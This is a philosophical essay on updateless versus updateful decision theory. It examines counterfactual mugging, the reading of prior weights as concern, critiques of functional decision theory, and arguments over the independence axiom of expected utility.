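Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, allows for partial updating in another way. In *Coherent Care*, he argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. But an agent may be uncertain what it might care about, and one of his proposals represents this uncertainty by dividing the worlds into groups. A policy is acceptable only if no other policy does better for one group without doing worse for another. If heads and tails are separate groups, both paying and refusing are acceptable in the one-sided mugging, because paying helps one group and hurts the other. If they form a single group, the agent has to pay. In the two-sided mugging, never paying is unacceptable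 even with separate groups, because always paying gives $9,900 instead of nothing whichever way the coin lands. The proposal therefore allows an agent to update, but not if all its selves end up worse off than they could have been.

### A defence of updating

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends updating by evidential decision theorists, including on their own position. He takes the weights to be beliefs about which world is real. He says that when he forms beliefs, he doesn't seem to be asking how much he cares about different possible worlds.

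He responds to a Dutch book against Sleeping Beauty that he takes from Briggs (2010). For example, on Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15.60 on heads and loses $14.70 on tails, which is worth $0.45 to her. Each time she wakes, she is offered a bet that loses $19.70 on heads and wins $5.30 on tails. If she treats being awake as evidence for the world with more awakenings, she gives tails a probability of 2/3. She also counts the winnings on tails twice, because she knows she will choose the same way on both days. The second bet is then worth 1/3 × (−$19.70) + 2/3 × $10.60 = $0.50, so she accepts it. Together, the bets lose her $4.10 whichever way the coin landed.

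DiGiovanni replies that an agent chooses only among the actions available to it. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she should commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she has no Sunday decision left to make when she wakes, and the second bet is a good one by her present beliefs. He takes the same view of counterfactual mugging. Someone who can commit beforehand should do so, but someone "born into" the problem shouldn't pay. He says the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". He grants that he can't call people wrong if they accept, as a basic principle, that decisions should be best by the prior.

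In his case against dynamic consistency, DiGiovanni allows that an earlier and a later self can mostly share values and differ only in their evidence. This fits the fixed function well. On his account, the two selves can work against each other without anything having gone wrong with either one's values.

He also objects to choosing an update rule by how well its bets turn out. The Dutch book and similar objections apply only to evidential decision theorists, and most apply only to those who care about others in the same situation. Someone persuaded by them would have to change her beliefs about the world whenever she became more or less altruistic, which seems odd. But his objection has little force against someone who reads the weights as concern, since it isn't odd for her values to depend on how altruistic she is.

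DiGiovanni adds that refusing to update on one's position can also lead to bad bets, partly because of indexical concern. In one of his cases, ten people enter a room and a coin is flipped. On heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and on tails they all do. In one version, everyone with a jacket may accept a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose someone who cares only about her own money gets a jacket. She reasons that somebody was bound to get one on heads, so her having one is no evidence about the coin. She then values the bet at 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 and accepts. Yet before anyone had a jacket, a policy of accepting was worth 0.05 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.40 to each person. If she instead conditions on having a jacket herself, heads has a probability of 1/11 and she refuses, which is also the better policy under the prior.

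Dai replies that such updating might become rare. If you expect your future self to act against your present preferences because it updates or has indexical values, you may not want to fix its actions in advance, because it will be better than you at working out what to do. You could instead make it updateless and remove its indexical values. If many agents do this, most agent-moments (agents considered at a single moment) will descend from agents that made the change, and hardly any agent-moments will update as DiGiovanni recommends. Dai finds it strange that the philosophically correct procedure should be so rare.

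DiGiovanni answered that such an agent would keep the prior it had when it changed itself, so it would already have updated on everything it learned before then. Dai conceded that updating might be correct for people with indexical values, and that we may be among the few agent-moments that have them. But he asked whether having indexical values is itself correct, and if so, why so few agent-moments would have them. DiGiovanni replied that the others don't update because their predecessors bound them, and nobody bound him. He seems to be right about this, because the fact that most agents are bound gives an unbound agent no reason to act as they do.

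Dai's next argument is harder to answer. You might resolve today that if you ever become convinced that updatelessness is right, you will adopt it with today's prior, not the one you have by then. When that day comes, you might reflect that at fifteen you would have made the same resolution with an earlier prior had you known about the idea, and wonder why you shouldn't correct that accident and act as if you had. DiGiovanni says this would correct a mistake only from the perspective of a hypothetical predecessor, which isn't his own. Dai thinks our conscious minds don't run a well-defined decision theory that could settle the matter, and he doesn't know what philosophy will eventually recommend. This returns them to the choice between freezing and rewinding. DiGiovanni's answer relies on treating his present perspective as the one that counts, which someone tempted to rewind has come to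 doubt.

### What could show that concern is indexical

An agent's choices can show whether its concern depends on its position, but not whether its weights change or a fixed function specifies them for every position. Dai's copying case is a good test of this dependence if the chooser knows which copy he is. Both copies exist, so if he takes 1 unit for himself over 2 for the other, his reason can't be that he thinks the other copy is unreal. The reward has to be a private pleasure rather than money, because an altruist might let the other copy have the larger sum whether or not his concern for himself is indexical.

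Another test is to correct the agent's beliefs about who it is. Suppose a man who thinks he is the original learns that he is the copy. If his concern is indexical, he will start to favour the copy's body over the original's. If his concern is fixed on a particular person, as in Dai's design with a built-in description, he will go on favouring the original over himself.

Indexical concern is harder to test for in the case of excluded worlds. Someone might refuse to pay Omega even when the price and prize are hospital donations. He may think that only one world exists and care about everyone in it, so that his concern is not indexical. Or he may think that all possible worlds are real but care only about the people in his own, so that even his altruism is indexical. He may also just doubt Omega's predictions. Since he refuses in every case, we would need to know which worlds he thinks exist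 and how far he trusts Omega.

We would have to look inside the agent to tell changing weights from a fixed function. One program might delete the weight it gave heads when it sees tails, while another keeps the whole table. If both misread the coin and later notice, only the second can look up the correct row. But that is a difference in what they store, and it is doubtful that this decides whether an agent's values have changed. We don't even know what to look for in humans. A commenter under Dai's post asked whether people are really egoists, or altruists with an implicit false belief that other people's experiences are less real than their own. He could imagine neuroscience supporting either answer, but he thought that deciding which results would support which answer is itself a moral question.

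## The argument that never updating is the default

Suppose that the weights do measure concern and that conditioning does change them. Decision theorists usually expect people who reject updating to defend themselves. On this supposition the demand seems to go the other way, because an agent doesn't normally have a reason to give up what it cares about. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent's prior weights express how much it cares about each world.
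2. Conditioning on evidence changes those weights, so it changes what the agent cares about.
3. Judged by its present aims, an agent has no reason to change its aims.
4. An agent that can choose will therefore keep its weights, whatever it observes, and pick its policies by them.

The conclusion is that never updating is the default and updating needs a justification. This would explain why Garrabrant expects agents that are stable under reflection to keep caring about excluded worlds.

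### Weights that are partly beliefs

Premise 1 is that the weights measure how much an agent cares about each world. Someone who takes them to be beliefs about which world is real can reject the argument at this premise, since evidence about which world is real is a good reason to change such beliefs, whatever one's aims.

The consequences of a mixed view depend on how belief and concern combine. A weight might be the probability that a world is real multiplied by how much the agent would care about it if it were. Once the coin lands tails, the probability of heads is zero, so the product is zero however much the agent would have cared. The argument then fails as completely as if the weights were all belief. Alternatively, the agent might give most of its concern to the real world and divide a share *k* among all possible worlds by their prior weights. After tails in counterfactual mugging,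 paying is worth −$100 by the larger part of its concern and $4,950 by the smaller part, so the agent pays if *k* is above about 2 percent. The default argument applies only to the smaller part.

Some people also doubt that anyone can care about a world without believing, at some level, that it is real. If they are right, premise 1 depends after all on the belief that other possible worlds exist. Dai's version of the caring reading includes that belief, but it is a large assumption to start from.

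Premise 2 fails if the agent has always cared about "my own world", whichever that turns out to be. Such an agent still reverses its plans in the mugging, so it has the same motive to commit itself beforehand. One could restate the rest of the argument in terms of plans instead of aims.

### Reasons to change one's aims

Suppose a forester wants above all to keep a wood standing, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to clear it. He foresees that the wood would not survive if he took the pill, so he refuses. He only has to judge the pill by the aim he has now, and needn't think that aim is better than the one the pill would give him.

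Premise 3 generalises from cases like this, and it needs qualifying. The forester's own aim may favour taking the pill if someone will plant ten woods elsewhere in return. He also has no reason to protect an aim that will never affect what he does. In separable problems, an agent that drops excluded worlds acts like one that doesn't, so an agent choosing by its present weights should be indifferent between dropping them and not. It has a reason to keep its weights only if it thinks it might face linked problems. If it puts the chance of meeting Nesov's Omega at one in a million, keeping them is worth about half a cent. "Default" is a strong word for so small a preference, though the preference may be much larger for an agent that other agents often predict.

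People also revise their aims and are glad they did. In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, one commenter points out that people who have matured tend to describe the change as discovering who they should be, and asks whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have been able to fix their values permanently.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, show how an agent can gain by working on its values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. Each sees only two options, dividing it or fighting over it, and values them equally. On reflection, the arborist realises that he mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that she mainly wants the rind. The option of dividing the orange then splits into a division that suits them both and one that suits neither. London and Mohseni call this refinement,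 and prove that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under quite general conditions.

To see why this works for a single agent, suppose the baker values a share of the orange at 0, the same as walking away. She then distinguishes a share with the rind, worth 3 to her, from a share without it, worth −3. If she thinks each equally likely, a share is still worth 0 on average, so her old judgement wasn't wrong. But now she can ask for the rind, and she gains 3 by her old standards as well as her new ones, because the new values only add detail that the old ones left out. London and Mohseni assume that an agent can't predict which way a refinement will move its judgements.

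So premise 3 is too strong as it stands. Dropping a world is like refinement in this sense in one respect, which is that the agent can't predict the direction of the change. Before the toss, it expects its weight on heads to become 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages to its current 0.5. In other respects, dropping a world is nearly the opposite of refinement. Refinement draws distinctions that the agent had overlooked, but after tails, the updateful agent becomes indifferent between a heads world where it gets $10,000 and a heads world where it gets nothing, which it distinguished before the toss. Refinement also leaves the agent better off by its old standards, whereas an agent that drops heads gives up $4,950 by its old weights. London and Mohseni separate their results from "transformative" experiences that change what a person wants, and dropping a world seems closer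 to these.

A defender of updating could instead argue that an agent might, on reflection, split "I get $10,000" into "I get it in the world that turns out to be real" and "I get it in a world that doesn't", and find that it had only ever valued the first. This would be a refinement, but the agent could make it by thinking before the toss, so seeing tails wouldn't change its aims. A defender who argues this way rejects premise 2 but doesn't challenge premise 3, restricted to changes that aren't refinements.

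### The weights an agent would freeze

Premise 4 has a simple proof under idealised assumptions. Suppose an agent can replace itself with any successor before it sees any evidence, and that everyone else responds only to what the successor would do. Each successor then amounts to a policy π, which the agent values at V(π) using its own weights. An updateless successor with the same weights follows a policy that maximises V(π), so no successor is worth more. An updateful successor is worth as much only if its choices form a policy that also maximises V(π). In the mugging, the updateless successor is worth $4,950 and the updateful one is worth nothing.

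But others may respond to more than what the successor does. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) published a referee report on a paper in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would be best. Schwarz imagines someone who offers only bad choices to people who follow FDT and great choices to people who follow causal decision theory. An engineer who expected an agent to meet such a person would be wise not to build it to follow FDT.

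The proof also doesn't show that the successor must keep the old weights, since any successor that pays after tails is worth $4,950. Schwarz describes another way to design agents that do well when others predict them, by changing what they want. A proud man may prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer, and nobody who knows this will blackmail him. He reasons in the ordinary way but has unusual tastes. Similarly, an agent that conditions on everything but would rather lose $100 than let Omega down will pay after tails without caring about the heads worlds.

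The idealisation also ignores how hard it is for an agent to reason about successors as complex as itself. A tiling theorem is a proof that agents of some type would choose successors of the same type. In the discussion of Demski's *In defense of open-minded UDT* (2024), one participant knew of no such theorem for UDT, and Demski was still working on tiling theorems when he wrote *Coherent Care*.

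Even with these idealisations, the proof uses whatever weights the agent has when it chooses its successor. For example, an agent might learn the result of one fair coin on Monday and another on Wednesday. It begins by conditioning, as most people do, and sees tails on Monday. On Tuesday, it gains the power to choose its successor.

| Monday's coin, Wednesday's coin | Weight on Sunday | Weight on Tuesday |
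|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose Omega will offer Nesov's deal on each coin at the end of the week. By Tuesday's weights, a policy of paying if Wednesday's coin lands tails is worth $4,950. Paying for Monday's tails is worth −$100, because the agent now gives no weight to the worlds where it would have been rewarded. It therefore chooses a successor that pays for Wednesday's coin and refuses to pay for Monday's. By Sunday's weights, both policies were worth $4,950, but on Tuesday the agent no longer has those weights and would return to them only if someone gave it more than $100.

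The agent freezes its current weights and doesn't return to earlier ones. DiGiovanni gave this answer to Dai in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He sees no benefit in un-learning what he already knows, because he thinks not updating is ultimately justified by how he expects it to help him in the future. The four premises therefore support never updating again, which is a weaker conclusion than never updating at all. Readers of the argument have been conditioning on evidence for years, so if they accepted it today, they would pay Omega for coins whose results they have yet to learn, refuse to pay for coins they have already seen, and refuse the Omega who asks for money because the sky is blue.

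### Whose prior

Under UDT, an agent chooses by its prior, and the two coins show that this prior could be Sunday's weights, Tuesday's, or something earlier than either. In *Coherent Care*, Demski counts this as a disadvantage. UDT finds the best policy for a given problem only once someone supplies the prior, while its rivals need only the agent's present state. Someone must also decide, for instance, which mathematical truths the prior should include.

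A prior need not be a state the agent was ever in, so going back further than Sunday need not mean finding her first state. Meacham discusses several accounts of the ur-prior, the fixed function that a person conditions on her present evidence to get her beliefs. In his example of lost evidence, someone sees a coin land heads and later forgets the result. She must stay certain of heads for the rest of her life if she only ever conditions her previous beliefs, but her credence in heads returns to 50 percent if she conditions an ur-prior on the evidence she has now.

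One account identifies the ur-prior with the person's initial beliefs. On the caring reading, the ur-prior would be the pattern of concern she started life with. That pattern may be on record for software, but newborn babies probably don't have one so definite.

On another account, the ur-prior contains the beliefs a person *should* have if she had no evidence. Nobody has ever been in that position, so an agent that acts on this prior isn't returning to beliefs it once held. It would need to know how much one ought to care about each world before knowing anything. Dai preferred the caring reading because the weights can be arbitrary, and if so, there may be no right amount to care.

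A third account treats the ur-prior as a person's current standards for weighing evidence. Meacham gives the example of two theories that fit the evidence equally well, one simpler and the other more unified. If someone comes to value unification more, her ur-prior changes, and her beliefs may change too, even though she has observed nothing new. He finds one group of proposals that appeal to evidential standards especially promising.

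This account is the most helpful one for the defender of never updating. If my weights for all possible worlds are standards I hold today, then acting on them doesn't mean obeying an earlier self. DiGiovanni's reply that a predecessor's perspective isn't his own would no longer apply. He could still say that the aims he acts on are the conditioned ones. But he would then have two sets of weights at once, and premise 3 doesn't settle which set represents his present aims.

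Finally, an ur-prior might be any function that yields the person's beliefs at each time when conditioned on her evidence at that time. A woman who has only ever seen a blue sky will have the same beliefs throughout her life whether her ur-prior gives a green sky a weight of 0.001 or 0.9, because her evidence has always excluded it. But suppose Omega asks her for $100 because the sky is blue, and would have given her $10,000 if it were green. She should pay if the weight of a green sky is above about 0.0099. This account doesn't fix that weight, so it can't settle what she should do in the kind of case where updateless agents need a prior.

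None of these accounts is an argument against conditioning, and Meacham's rule requires it. He describes something an updateless agent could use as a prior, but gives no reason to use it without conditioning.

Some defenders of updatelessness would also let the prior change. In the discussion of *In defense of open-minded UDT*, one of the people who first proposed "open-minded updatelessness" describes two ways to revise the prior. The agent may become aware of possibilities it had never considered, or it may reflect on the principles for setting a prior. These changes look more like London and Mohseni's refinements than like dropping worlds, so premise 3 in its restricted form permits them. But people often become aware of a new possibility by observing something, so an agent would need a way to include the possibility without also treating the observation as evidence.

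### The agent that refuses

If conditioning on tails changed an agent's aims, it has no reason, given its current aims, to care about heads again. Premise 3 thus protects the agent that refuses to pay as well as the one that kept its weights and pays. On the caring reading, someone who pays can't accuse the refuser of an error. She can say that she wants something he doesn't, but not that he has failed to get what he wants.

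DiGiovanni himself speaks in terms of caring when he replies to Dai's point that few agent-moments would share his values. In the same discussion, he says he simply doesn't care about counterfactual worlds when the real one has problems to fix. He also quotes Hedden, who argues that it begs the question to call a person irrational because her selves at different times predictably do badly as a group. Groups of different people often do this without anyone being irrational, and Hedden thinks the same is true of one person's selves.

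The conclusion that updating "needs a justification" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom updating must be justified. The self before the toss would object to updating, and the self after tails would object to reversing the update. Only the earlier self might be able to constrain the other, by binding it in advance, because nothing done after tails can stop conditioning that has already happened.

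### Decisions with a shared purpose

Demski would reply that the selves before and after the toss are parts of one agent, whose decisions should share a purpose. In *Coherent Care*, he compares this to the way an animal's parts suit its life, as a shark's skin helps it glide through the water and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An updateful theory puts the two selves in conflict in the mugging, because under it the earlier self should buy a device that forces the agent to pay, while the later self should refuse if no device was available.

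He also thinks that the usual way of stating decision problems hides this conflict. If we see decision theory as a source of advice, we describe an agent's beliefs and options at one moment, which Demski calls a decision-point, and ask what it should do. If we see it as a guide to design, we put a whole decision procedure into a situation and look at the results, including what happens when a predictor asks how the agent would respond to something it may never see. On this view, the mugging is a process that includes a coin flip, and over many runs agents that pay receive an average of $4,950 while agents that refuse receive nothing.

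Demski rejects the natural compromise that the two approaches are about different questions, updateful theories about which action is best and updateless theories about which policy is best. He thinks a theory that evaluates each decision alone leaves out what makes the decisions belong to one agent.

The design approach doesn't favour updateless agents under every definition of a fair problem. Demski requires an agent's beliefs to match the problem it is in, and he considers two versions of this requirement. Under the first, the predictor may imagine you hearing "tails" when the coin landed heads, and your imagined self may be certain of tails. Updateless choice is then optimal. Under the second, the predictor may only imagine agents who know that they might be imaginary. If it imagines you once in the heads world, then half the times you hear "tails" are imagined. An updateful agent that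 wants money for the real person would put the chance of heads at 0.5 and pay, without caring about any excluded world. Demski prefers the first version because he thinks it covers more problems, but he can see himself deciding that the two are equally general.

It is difficult to use shared purpose as an argument against an agent that updates. On the caring reading, conditioning changes the agent's purpose, so the selves before and after the toss have different purposes. Demski's principle would then imply that the updater isn't a single agent in linked problems. Hedden might readily accept this. To show that the updater goes wrong, we would need a further reason why it should want to be one agent.

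Demski allows for agents that are unsure what to care about, which leaves room for some that update. He suggests that the result of Omega's coin may be part of this uncertainty, so an agent may refuse to pay because it wants its utility in the real world and not in some other one. He is unsure of the details and says the picture isn't fully worked out. This is still a considerable concession, because updateful and updateless agents can both be coherent by this standard, provided that updating doesn't leave all of an agent's selves worse off.

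### Judging acts by policies

Other philosophers reject the move from policies to acts altogether. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that FDT differs in kind from causal and evidential decision theory, which are standards for judging acts. FDT seems to judge acts by whether they fit the best way of deciding, as a rule-consequentialist judges acts by whether they conform to the best set of rules. MacAskill thinks we can judge acts and ways of deciding separately. Under causal decision theory, it can be rational to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also rational to become the kind of person who cooperates, if others will treat you better for it. Cooperating is still irrational, even though it results from a disposition that it was rational to have.

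His main example is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is now dead put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put nothing in either. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again. According to FDT, you should take the left box, even though you will burn to death.

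The recommendation makes sense by the prior weights. As in the transparent Newcomb problem, your policy affects what you see. If you would take the left box even with a bomb in it, you almost certainly find no bomb and save $100, and you burn with a probability of 10⁻²⁴. This policy is better unless burning to death is at least 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar. But you can see the bomb, so you are certain what each action will bring. Under MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle, someone with that certainty should take the action that brings the most utility. He considers this one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, and FDT violates it.

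On the caring reading, it is less clear that taking the left box violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Someone who still cares about the worlds without a bomb can be certain which world she is in and still value her policy by what it does in all of them. If her utility includes everything she cares about, she follows Guaranteed Payoffs when she takes the left box. The caring reading therefore answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't make the choice attractive, because she has to care enough about saving $100 in other worlds to burn for it. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that premise 1 describes what they care about.

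MacAskill also objects to judging choices by their expected utility under the prior. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus, he says, you should still choose avocado by this standard. Demski replies in the comments that the best policy under the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to like. If your prior gave avocado a 70 percent chance, always choosing avocado is worth 0.7 of a good sandwich, while choosing the one you like is worth 1. Demski is right about this case because the sandwich problem is separable. On the bomb case, he argues that anyone who states a problem must have in mind some way that agents come to face it. He thinks the statement of Bomb implies other possible outcomes, and that we may count them. MacAskill would presumably reply that how someone does in worlds she isn't in is not a compelling test of what she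 should do, and the sandwich example doesn't address that objection.

Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He grants that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime would consider how often it gets blackmailed, but he thinks how to design an agent is a different question from what the agent should do now.

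He adds a case in which following FDT makes someone's life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. If he follows FDT, he therefore has children. But he already exists when he makes the choice, so having children makes him miserable without giving him anything he lacked.

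Schwarz admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement about blackmail from neutral premises. The caring reading offers an explanation. If one side still cares how often people like them get blackmailed across all possible worlds, and the other cares only about getting out of their current trouble, the two disagree about what matters, and an argument about rationality won't settle that.

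A forum post of July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, proposes a compromise in which academic decision theory keeps the word "rational" and updatelessness becomes the study of what to commit oneself to. In a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a predictor finds you dying in the desert and will drive you to a city only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 once you are safe. Paying gains you nothing once you are in the city, but you would have wanted to commit to it beforehand. The author therefore suggests making a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps this commitment pays out of something like loyalty to a past self, while agreeing with MacAskill that the act, taken alone, is irrational. The author claims that this gives the same advice as FDT without strange claims about other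 realities, though he prefers a different framing and thinks nobody can avoid the metaphysics in the end.

On this proposal, an agent needn't care about excluded worlds at all. It conditions as usual and then keeps any commitments it has made. Updating is again the default, as most decision theorists hold, and each commitment must be justified by some expected benefit.

The author thinks that it is good by definition to make the general commitment as soon as possible. This seems right for future problems. For a coin that has already landed, the commitment comes too late to bring any benefit the agent still cares about, just as it did for the agent on Tuesday. An agent that pays for Monday's coin must have some other reason, perhaps loyalty to a self that never made the promise, or continued care about the worlds where the coin landed heads.

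## Whether expected utility itself assumes that other branches stop mattering

So far, agents that pay Omega and agents that refuse have both valued their options by adding up weighted utilities. Scott Garrabrant thinks an agent that never updates should doubt this method too. In a LessWrong discussion, he called expected utility maximisation a mistake. As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes or implies that someone who makes an observation stops caring about the worlds where the observation went differently. If he is right, updateless agents use a formula whose usual justification they must reject.

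### The independence axiom

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Garrabrant rejects one of these conditions, the independence axiom. Write *p*L + (1 − *p*)N for a lottery that gives L with probability *p* and N otherwise. An agent satisfies the axiom if, for any L, M and N and any *p* above zero, it prefers L to M exactly when it prefers

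*p*L + (1 − *p*)N to *p*M + (1 − *p*)N.

An agent that maximises expected utility always satisfies this, because N adds the same amount to both sides.

Most people find the axiom plausible because only one of the two results will happen. In 2009 Dai expressed this by asking why events in other possible worlds should affect what you prefer in this one, if only one world is actual. He doubted that the axiom makes sense when the uncertainty is about where you are and both places are real. In his example, you and a copy of yourself each choose between two vaccines, and you want at least one of you to get one that works. Which vaccine is better for you to take depends on which one the copy takes.

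The same problem can arise for someone who thinks all possible worlds are real. Suppose she wants an owl species to survive in at least one of them. She will care less about saving it here if it is safe in another world, just as a conservationist might care less about saving it on one island if it is safe on another. No weighted sum of what happens in each world separately can represent this preference. So the caring reading weakens the case for expected utility even before any evidence arrives.

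### The switch and the two pennies

Garrabrant's example of the mistake comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which adapts a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

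Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second, but no utility function fits both answers. If u($0) = 0, taking A in the first choice means u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × u($1 million) > 0.45 × u($5 million), which favours A in the second choice as well. The second choice is a 50 percent chance of facing the first, with nothing otherwise, so these people violate independence.

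Yudkowsky tries to show that they also waste money. A switch is set to A, and he will toss a coin. On heads you get nothing, and on tails you get option A or B from the first choice, depending on the switch. Before the toss you face the second choice, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. You now compare $1 million for certain with a 90 percent chance of $5 million, and pay another penny to move the switch back to A. You have spent two pennies and the switch is where it started.

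Yudkowsky's argument drops the heads branch between the two payments. He writes that you have observed the coin and "updated on its state", and from then on he treats you as someone facing the first choice. But a person could still evaluate the whole plan after seeing tails. For her, the switch still offers a choice between a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of $5 million, just as it did before the toss. She prefers the latter, which her first penny bought her, so she doesn't pay the second.

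Ignoring the heads branch here doesn't require an agent to stop caring about it. The doctor who never conditions can leave out the negative-result worlds only because she values a policy by a sum over worlds. Yudkowsky's argument is meant to persuade people who don't value policies this way, and for them the heads branch can affect the choice even though the switch changes nothing there. To get the second penny, he has to assume that the heads branch doesn't affect the choice, which is close to what he set out to prove.

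### A couple who remember California

Garrabrant's example of a reasonable agent that violates independence is a married couple. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would move to Boston. But there is an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They decide to take the job if he gets it and move to Atlanta if he doesn't, since Bob does well in most of the possibilities.

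To put numbers on this, suppose the couple rank plans by multiplying Bob's expected utility by Alice's.

| Plan | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Boston | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 2.4 | 19.68 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 2.0 | 17.6 |

If the job falls through, someone might offer to let them switch to Boston for a penny, expecting them to prefer Boston to Atlanta again. They refuse because they still take the California worlds into account, in which Bob would have done well.

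One objection is that Bob should compensate Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant grants that if they could transfer benefits freely, they should maximise a sum, but he chose a large decision so that compensation would not obviously be possible. Another objection is that the couple's outcomes should include whether Bob got the offer, so that "Atlanta after losing California" and "Atlanta when California was never possible" can have different utilities. This restores expected utility, but only by including the excluded branch in the description of the surviving one.

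### Hammond's derivation and Machina's parent

Economists had already argued about the same step. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derives the expected utility formula from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees, whose branches are choices and chance events and whose tips are consequences. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a machine-written summary of the argument, and Hammond called the summary very good.

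Two of Hammond's conditions matter most here. The first, which he calls "consequentialism", requires the agent to end up with the same consequences in any two decision trees that make the same consequences achievable, whatever the trees' shape. The second, which he calls "consistency", requires the agent, at any point in a tree, to treat what lies ahead as a problem in its own right. Other economists usually mean the second condition when they speak of consequentialism.

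Hammond's conditions imply independence. Suppose an agent prefers L to M. In one tree, chance moves first and gives the agent N with probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise the agent chooses between L and M. By consequentialism it ignores N and takes L. In another tree, the agent chooses at the start between *p*L + (1 − *p*)N and *p*M + (1 − *p*)N. The same consequences are achievable, so by the shape condition it must choose the lottery containing L. Hammond applies his conditions to every finite tree, and also requires that a small change in the odds not suddenly make an acceptable option unacceptable. Together, these conditions imply expected utility.

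Garrabrant's description fits this proof exactly, since N drops out by stipulation. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the stipulation. In his example, a parent has one treat and two children, and doesn't mind which gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. Independence forbids this preference, because it requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as each of them. If the coin favours the first child, a sensible parent gives that child the treat. A parent who ignored the other branch would face the same problem as before the toss, and so would toss again, without end.

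Machina argues that a risk that someone bore but that didn't come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes a passage in which he calls Hammond's rule essentially a dynamic version of the separability that people with such preferences reject.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why the parent shouldn't toss again. They think that having had a fair chance is a benefit in itself, even to the child who loses, and that breaking the plan destroys that benefit. If the parent tosses again only when the first child wins, that child's overall chance falls to a quarter and the other's rises to three quarters. A parent who would toss again after either result keeps the chances equal, but faces the same question after the second toss.

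Many people don't behave like Machina's parent. *When Fairness Isn't Fair* summarises a laboratory experiment in which the most common pattern was to choose the option that was fair beforehand, then switch to the one that was fair afterwards. The experimenters also tested whether people wanted to commit themselves and how they planned for each contingency. They found strong support for the view that these people are consistent over time and don't follow consequentialism, even though switching looks like dynamic inconsistency. The experiment is evidence about what people value, but it can't show that they are right to value it.

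Johanna Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that Hammond's two conditions rely on different ideas of what an agent is trying to achieve. An agent that aims for the best prospects still open to it should ignore closed branches, but has no reason to do what it would have chosen at the start. If its ends include the prospects it originally faced, it should follow the original plan, but has no reason to ignore closed branches. Each idea supports only one of the conditions, so under either idea the argument fails against an agent that violates independence.

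On the caring reading, an agent that pursues only open prospects has stopped caring about the excluded worlds, and its ends do change as evidence arrives. Thoma also notes that if attitudes to whole prospects count as ends, someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could choose a safe option that turns out worse in every possible state, and we could not call that irrational. Machina's defence of the parent therefore risks counting far stranger preferences as rational.

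### Which conditions fit together

Bradley and Stefánsson also use a condition they call Reduction, which an agent satisfies if she ranks plans the same way she ranks the one-off lotteries they amount to. Anyone who satisfies Reduction and consequentialism but violates independence will be dynamically inconsistent in some tree. The common answers to Allais's problem violate independence, so someone who gives them has to give up Reduction, consequentialism or dynamic consistency, and which one she gives up determines how she uses the switch.

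| She gives up | What she does |
|---|---|
| Her pair of answers | Never pays to undo a switch |
| Dynamic consistency | Pays to move the switch to B, then pays to move it back |
| Consequentialism | Pays to move the switch to B and leaves it there |
| Reduction | Expects to move it back, so leaves it at A |

The person who gives up Reduction avoids wasting pennies but doesn't get the gamble she initially prefers. As Thoma points out, such an agent would pay to bind herself, and so lose money for certain compared with someone who could simply stick to the plan.

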